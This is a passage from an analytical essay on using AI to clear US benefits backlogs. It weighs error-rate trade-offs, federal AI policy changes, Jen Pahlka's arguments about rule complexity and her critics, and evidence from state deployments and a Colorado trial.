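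| Ineligible people wrongly approved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total errors | 5,000 (5%) | 3,400 (3.4%) |

The AI-assisted process is clearly better on average. It makes a third fewer errors and saves applicants four million days of waiting in total. But for eligible people with irregular earnings, the chance of a wrongful denial rises from 5 percent to 25 percent, while for the other 72,000 it falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

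This gets worse when people are assessed more than once. If staff make mistakes at random, they would wrongly deny only about 20 of the 8,000 at both application and renewal. But if the software misreads irregular earnings, it will deny the same 2,000 people each time.

The speed of correction matters too. If the state takes 60 days to correct a wrongful denial, eligible people go without benefits for a total of 240,000 days under the current process and 144,000 under the AI-assisted one. That advantage disappears if corrections under the new process take more than 100 days, perhaps because nobody can explain the decision. The four million days of waiting saved is still far more, but waiting 40 days longer is a different kind of harm from going without food money for half a year, so the totals aren't enough to decide which process is better.

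A single software change can fix a systematic error for everyone, but somebody has to find the error first. An audit of 1,000 random applications would find about 24 wrongful denials, which looks like an improvement on the current 40. If the auditors sorted the cases by type of income, they would see that about 20 of the 24 came from a group of only 80 people. An article in The Hill suggests a related safeguard, which is to have people decide some of the cases and compare their decisions with the software's. Neither check needs years of consultation, but both need staff who know which groups to look at and have access to the data.

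### After the rules changed

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered OMB to revise its memo. A coalition led by the ACLU (2025) urged the administration to keep the minimum practices. It noted that Congress had imposed some of the duties, including the requirement that agencies inventory their AI uses, so revoking the order did not remove them.

OMB's replacement memo, issued in April 2025, kept much of the earlier policy despite the change of president. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must still test a system before deploying it, assess and monitor its effects, provide human oversight and offer appeals. They must also seek feedback from users and the public. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.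 Of Pahlka's four barricades, the memo removed two and kept two in a looser form.

The government was cutting capacity at the same time. Moynihan, in *A conversation with Jen Pahlka*, writes that DOGE largely forced out the people in the federal government who worked on improving public services. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that another early target was a small office that checks the security of cloud services. By October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture was saying that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. The memo still requires human oversight for high-impact uses, but that requirement does not provide the staff to carry it out.

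That same month, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) described problems with a program that uses AI to decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Cohen and Guariglia want stronger legal limits on automated decisions. Their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had to sue for information about the program.

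These events are equally consistent with Pahlka's view that looser rules achieve little without capable staff and her critics' view that people need protection from agencies whose leaders put savings first. The administration loosened the rules and cut the staff within months of each other, so the federal experience does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Pahlka now criticizes some state policy too. She told ChinaTalk that a New York law forbids changing government employees' jobs because of AI, and called it a terrible mistake. She appears to mean the LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The act protects state employees from losing their jobs, hours or pay because of AI, and it restricts the transfer of their existing duties to AI systems. Her summary is too broad, because the act does not forbid every change to a job. But the restriction on duties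 could still block a change she would welcome, such as letting software check routine claims while examiners take the difficult ones.

She expects New York to reconsider when neighboring states without such a law overtake it. States already report to the federal government how quickly they pay unemployment claims and process SNAP applications, so a large gap would be visible in those figures.

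## Is AI the right remedy for benefits backlogs?

Pahlka believes backlogs come mainly from rules that pile up for decades because nobody removes them. Her usual example is New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment regulations. When legislators called in the state's labor commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, to answer for his backlog during the pandemic, he brought the pages in boxes. Pahlka told UX Magazine that nobody can run a program reliably, or expand it quickly, under that many rules, though people wanted to blame the old computers or the frontline staff. The California claims processor who was still "the new guy" after 17 years had to learn a similar mass of rules.

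Asaro-Angelo was already making this argument in 2020. WOBM's *Computers alone won't fix unemployment system, says labor chief* reports that 1.5 million claims had come in since March, as many as in the previous three years, and that 30,000 to 40,000 laid-off workers were still waiting for a resolution. He said new computers would be nice but would not fix a complicated and rigid federal program.

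Pahlka describes the 7,119 pages as New Jersey's, but the columnist David Colborne, in The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, describes them as federal regulations and says more than 1,500 date from the pandemic. Asaro-Angelo, in *Prepared Remarks to the Senate Labor Committee*, likewise called unemployment insurance a federal program that limits what the state can change. If Colborne is right, New Jersey could repeal its own rules and still have most of the pages. Pahlka accepts that states would need the US Department of Labor's help to make large cuts.

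The rules can't be the whole explanation, because states were working under most of them before the pandemic, when payments were usually on time. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that 90 percent of payments were timely before the pandemic and 52 percent at the low point. The difference was the number of claims, which rose as much as 33-fold, according to Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation as Due Process*. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but staffing grew by only 42 percent. Complicated rules made that shortage harder to fill.

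### Coping with rules or cutting them

Pahlka would rather use AI to propose simpler rules than let it master the existing ones on the government's behalf. She told the Senate that letting AI master the rules is "appealing in the short term and very dangerous in the long term," because eventually one algorithm would deal with another at a level of complexity no human could follow. She pointed to the Pentagon, whose policies are as long as 100 copies of *War and Peace*, and said she did not want to live in a world where only an AI could tell soldiers when they may shoot.

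Her organization has started trying this with two states she does not name. The first steps are small, such as finding where a statute or regulation requires a handwritten signature for no good reason. Interlocking rules are much harder to fix. Each safeguard may be worth having on its own, but together they stop the program from doing its job, so somebody has to choose which ones to give up. Pahlka thinks AI can help set out those choices, but reasonable people will disagree about them.

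Pahlka expects resistance even to the easy cuts. "There are constituencies for every dumb thing," she told ChinaTalk. Legislators often settle on procedures because they cannot agree on a goal. One may want unemployment insurance to keep people out of poverty, while another may care most that nobody undeserving gets paid. A language model can shorten the resulting rules only if someone tells it which aim should take priority.

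Pahlka says only that the rules should be "a lot less than 7,000" pages. She argues that nobody has tested politicians' will to simplify, because nobody has shown them what a simpler program would look like. That is plausible, and AI does make it easier to draft one. But she could not point to a legislature that had enacted such a draft in either interview.

Some unnecessary work can be cut without AI. Pahlka says her friend Marina Nitze found an agency typing carbon copies because it believed another agency required them. The second agency hated the copies and thought the first insisted on sending them.

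### Meyer's objection and Pahlka's reply

Erie Meyer was the first employee of the US Digital Service, and one of the team's early problems was a growing backlog of veterans' health care applications. The team watched veterans apply and saw them press "submit" repeatedly because they could not tell that the form had gone through. One line of code that confirmed the submission and blocked repeats stopped the flood of duplicate forms. In spring 2026, Meyer argued that philanthropy was making simple fixes like this harder to fund.

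In FedScoop's *When philanthropy mandates AI solutions, taxpayers pay the price*, Meyer writes that a team with an idea like that could not apply for many of today's grants. She says Steve Ballmer's and Bill Gates's philanthropies fund help for government only if it is "AI-enabled", and that Google.org is offering $30 million for public services on the condition that groups use generative or agentic AI. She suspects that the funders want customers for their AI investments. Her evidence for this motive is thin, but her complaint about the conditions does not depend on it, because a team that must use AI has an incentive to look for problems that suit AI.

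New Jersey's experience gives her some support, because ordinary design brought large gains there. The state's innovation chief told StateScoop that his office had cut the average time to fill out an unemployment application from nearly four hours to 24 minutes by rewriting confusing questions and testing them with users. U.S. Digital Response, which worked with the state, says the form launched in April 2024 takes 80 percent less time than the old one. Generative AI was added later to extend the approach to other parts of the system. Both figures come from organizations describing their own work, and a shorter form does not by itself speed up the decision.

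Pahlka replied with an essay titled "Yes, philanthropy should fund AI in government". According to Johnson's *The Responsible AI Cage*, she argued that agentic coding tools could shift power from vendors back to government. She also argued that people expect more from government now that they use AI to understand medical bills and leases and to file taxes, and that government should adapt to how people already use AI.

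Charley Johnson, who writes about technology and social change, thinks vendor lock-in is a real problem but objects to the argument from expectations. He says AI companies largely manufactured those expectations and profit when governments respond to them. He cites a Pew poll in which 56 percent of AI experts were enthusiastic about AI, compared with 17 percent of the general public. His larger worry is that people in the field now ask only how to adopt AI, so anyone who asks whether to adopt it looks naive. He argues that when a reformer as respected as Pahlka joins the effort to improve how governments adopt AI, it becomes harder to ask whether they should.

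His point about expectations is only partly persuasive. Pahlka made a similar argument in 2024, using online banking and ride-hailing as examples, and she said people wanted an answer about their check or their tax notice. People can want that without wanting AI. The second point is stronger, because grant conditions do settle whether to use AI before anyone has studied the problem. But that point is about how people in a field make decisions, and an unemployment office can't use it to judge whether a particular tool would help.

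### The $10 million call

Pahlka's fund and the Center for Civic Futures are backing a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, run through the center's Public Benefit Innovation Fund. In StateScoop, Pahlka and Cass Madison say they want to support teams that would use AI to deliver services better and teams that would tackle the obstacles that keep governments from building with AI. They say the need is urgent because states must carry out new federal requirements quickly on strained budgets, and because displaced workers may soon overload unemployment insurance again.

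Meyer's objection clearly applies to the first kind of grant. It applies less to the second, because slow purchasing and a lack of rights to code also hold back teams that don't use AI. A team could now have a coding agent write the veterans' one-line fix and arguably meet a funder's condition that it use AI. But the valuable part of that work was watching veterans use the form, which a grant for AI might not pay for.

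Pahlka and Meyer agree on more than their exchange suggests. Meyer asks why anyone would use AI to streamline a bad regulation instead of abolishing it, and Pahlka had already asked the Senate for a "spring cleaning" of the rules. Both also think governments are poor judges of the technology they buy. They disagree about whether money reserved for AI will help. Pahlka sees AI as a rare chance to make old rules visible and software affordable, while Meyer expects that restricting the money to AI will steer people away from the cheapest fix.

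### What the deployments show

Wisconsin made the boldest claim, that AI had eliminated its backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims in a month. The backlog had remained even after the state hired more than 1,300 people. Working with Google, the state trained a model on past decisions to score how likely each application was to deserve approval. The model handled only "holds", cases in which the agency could not immediately verify eligibility. It could lift a hold, which released the benefits, or leave it for a human, but officials stressed that nobody lost benefits because of it. One official said the AI had learned all the eligibility rules from four million past claims and "made no mistakes."

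Ho and colleagues recount that state auditors found otherwise. The agency had tested the model at the start but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. Projected weekly error rates over the six months of use ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent. These rates disprove the claim of "no mistakes", but they do not show that the model was worse than the staff. Under the federal quality measure, 29 to 33 percent of human decisions are faulty, but that figure includes procedural defects such as poor explanations, so it is not comparable with the model's error rate.

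The model also seems to have been only partly responsible for clearing the backlog. It removed 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, which Ho and colleagues roughly estimate was 22.5 percent of all holds removed in that period. It could have cleared 770,000 claims by itself only if one hold typically blocked four or five of them. That is possible, because people file claims weekly, but the state had also added staff and redesigned its application process after Google analyzed where claims got stuck.

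Simpler automation has had mixed results. Connecticut hired Deloitte to build a bot that prepared food benefit renewals for caseworkers. The bot saved time mostly on the easiest cases, and the average number of days to a decision went up. Officials thought poorly trained workers distrusted the bot and repeated its checks. Some workers thought its notes came from a colleague who was shirking. The number of days to a decision is an imperfect measure because it includes time spent waiting for applicants to reply.

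Nevada has a $1 million contract with Google for a tool that reads the transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a decision. Officials say it can cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes, and that a human reviews every case. Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation. Reading the transcript of a long hearing carefully takes more than five minutes, so the claimed saving depends on how much of the record the reviewer actually reads.

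### A controlled trial in Colorado

The most careful evidence comes from Colorado, where Magesh and colleagues tested AI on the questions that adjudicators send to workers and employers when it is unclear why someone left a job. One part of the system suggested follow-up topics. The adjudicator chose among them, and a second part drafted questions the adjudicator could edit. Because the agency required claims data to stay inside its own computing environment, the researchers used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which they trained on questions written by experienced staff.

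Eight adjudicators worked on 200 historical claims, using the tool every other week. Six reviewers compared the questionnaires in pairs without knowing which ones involved AI. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality.

The tool looked much better when compared with past practice. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions in 54 percent of comparisons and the questions the agency had originally sent in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, or they may have done better because they had a clearer screen, had no backlog, or knew they were being watched. An agency that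 only compared results before and after adopting AI would have credited the tool with gains that staff also made without it.

Two of the adjudicators wrote clearly better questionnaires with the tool, which closed the gap between them and their colleagues. That suggests AI could help most when an agency has just hired many inexperienced people, but two people are too few to establish it. The trial also tested a model far weaker than those available in late 2026, and it measured questionnaires, not final decisions or waiting times. A stronger model might well save time, but Pahlka would still ask whether the state needs to investigate so closely why people left their jobs.

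The SNAP Policy Navigator has a smaller role in the decision, since it gives caseworkers information and leaves determinations to them. In Pahlka's terms, a tool like this helps staff cope with the rules without changing them. It could still reduce the years a "new guy" spends learning the job.

Ho, who joined Pahlka in urging the Biden administration not to overburden low-risk AI, argues with his colleagues that due process requires agencies to evaluate these tools, but he does not conclude that states should avoid them. He and his colleagues also argue that agencies are able to do these evaluations. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, has measured its telephone help line for decades. In 1987, auditors found that 38 percent of its answers were wrong or incomplete. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 percent, although callers were waiting longer.

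### Medicaid work requirements

The largest test of AI as a remedy for benefits backlogs is about to begin, because 44 state Medicaid programs must re-examine the eligibility of millions of people by January 2027. Many will have to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* reports that six agencies have committed to using AI and 21 more are considering it. The Stanford researchers Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy think AI can do some of this work well, such as reading a scanned paystub or approving people whose eligibility is clear from existing data. They are much more cautious about using it to assess "medical frailty", an exemption that depends on judging how much an illness limits someone's ability to work.

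They also warn about incentives. From 2029, states whose eligibility error rate exceeds 3 percent will face financial penalties, but the rate counts only ineligible people who stay enrolled, not eligible people who lose coverage.

A simple calculation, not taken from Mello and Nagireddy, shows why this matters for a predictive model. Suppose the model estimates a probability p that a person is ineligible. Let K measure how bad it is to keep an ineligible person enrolled, and R how bad it is to remove an eligible one. Removing the person makes sense only if pK > (1 − p)R, or p > R/(R + K). If wrongful removal is four times as bad as wrongful enrollment, the state should remove people only when the model is more than 80 percent sure they are ineligible. If the state considers only the federal penalty, R is zero and any chance that a person is ineligible is enough to remove them. States also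 have to consider appeals, lawsuits and their own residents, but the penalty pushes them toward a lower threshold. Mello and Nagireddy want state officials, not vendors, to set the threshold, and want it to favor keeping people covered.

Competent technology may also make a harmful policy easier to sustain. A writer at Making Public Work calls the new verification systems "administrative burden as a service". In the writer's view, work requirements lower enrollment by making it harder to stay enrolled, so a vendor that builds a smooth system helps the policy reduce enrollment. The writer concedes that a well-built system would wrongly remove fewer people, but thinks the movement for state capacity avoids asking what work the state should be doing.

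Pahlka questions whether AI is the right remedy when the burden comes from work requirements. She describes them as rationing by friction, and says they direct benefits to people with the most time and support while those with the most chaotic lives drop out. If a government can't afford a program, she would rather it openly lowered the payments or the income limit, though she recommends neither. She also calls the requirements "welfare for Deloitte", one of the contractors that states pay to implement them.

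Yet she and Madison cite the same requirements as a reason for states to build with AI now. Her position is defensible, because someone who would otherwise lose coverage in 2027 can't wait for voters to repeal the law. But it is in tension with her argument that governments should implement policies faster so that voters feel the consequences by the next election. If good software spares most people the worst of the requirements, fewer voters will feel them. The objection is weakest against software that confirms eligibility from existing records, because such software removes the friction the policy relies on.

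### Access or fraud detection

Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), of Georgetown University's Beeck Center, argue in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that governments have so far used AI too much to catch problems and too little to help people get services. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Sidhu and Merluzzi note that about half of recent uses support internal functions such as finance and personnel, and that many uses involve fraud prevention or choosing whom to audit. The Medicare and Medicaid agency, for example, uses about 250 models to help review four to five million claims a day.

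The inventory is only weak evidence for this reading. The figure of one half comes from an analysis of the 2024 inventories, before the number of uses doubled, and software for managing buildings or personnel is not used to monitor the public. A count of uses also gives a small experiment the same weight as a system that checks millions of claims. Above all, states take most applications for SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so a federal list will leave out many of the tools that could shorten a backlog.

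Fraud detection can be compatible with access to benefits. During the pandemic, Pahlka saw extensive fraud in California's unemployment program, as well as "fraud prevention" that stopped legitimate claimants but few criminals. She thinks better detection would help preserve public support for paying people with legitimate claims.

Sidhu and Merluzzi's example of AI for access is a Wisconsin agency that used it to speed up occupational licensing. The agency issued 35 percent more licenses in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which meant an estimated $54 million in additional wages. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes or a rise in applications. But the license count does measure how many people got what they applied for, and Sidhu and Merluzzi want states to judge their AI by similar results: faster approvals, shorter waits and fewer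 wrongful denials.
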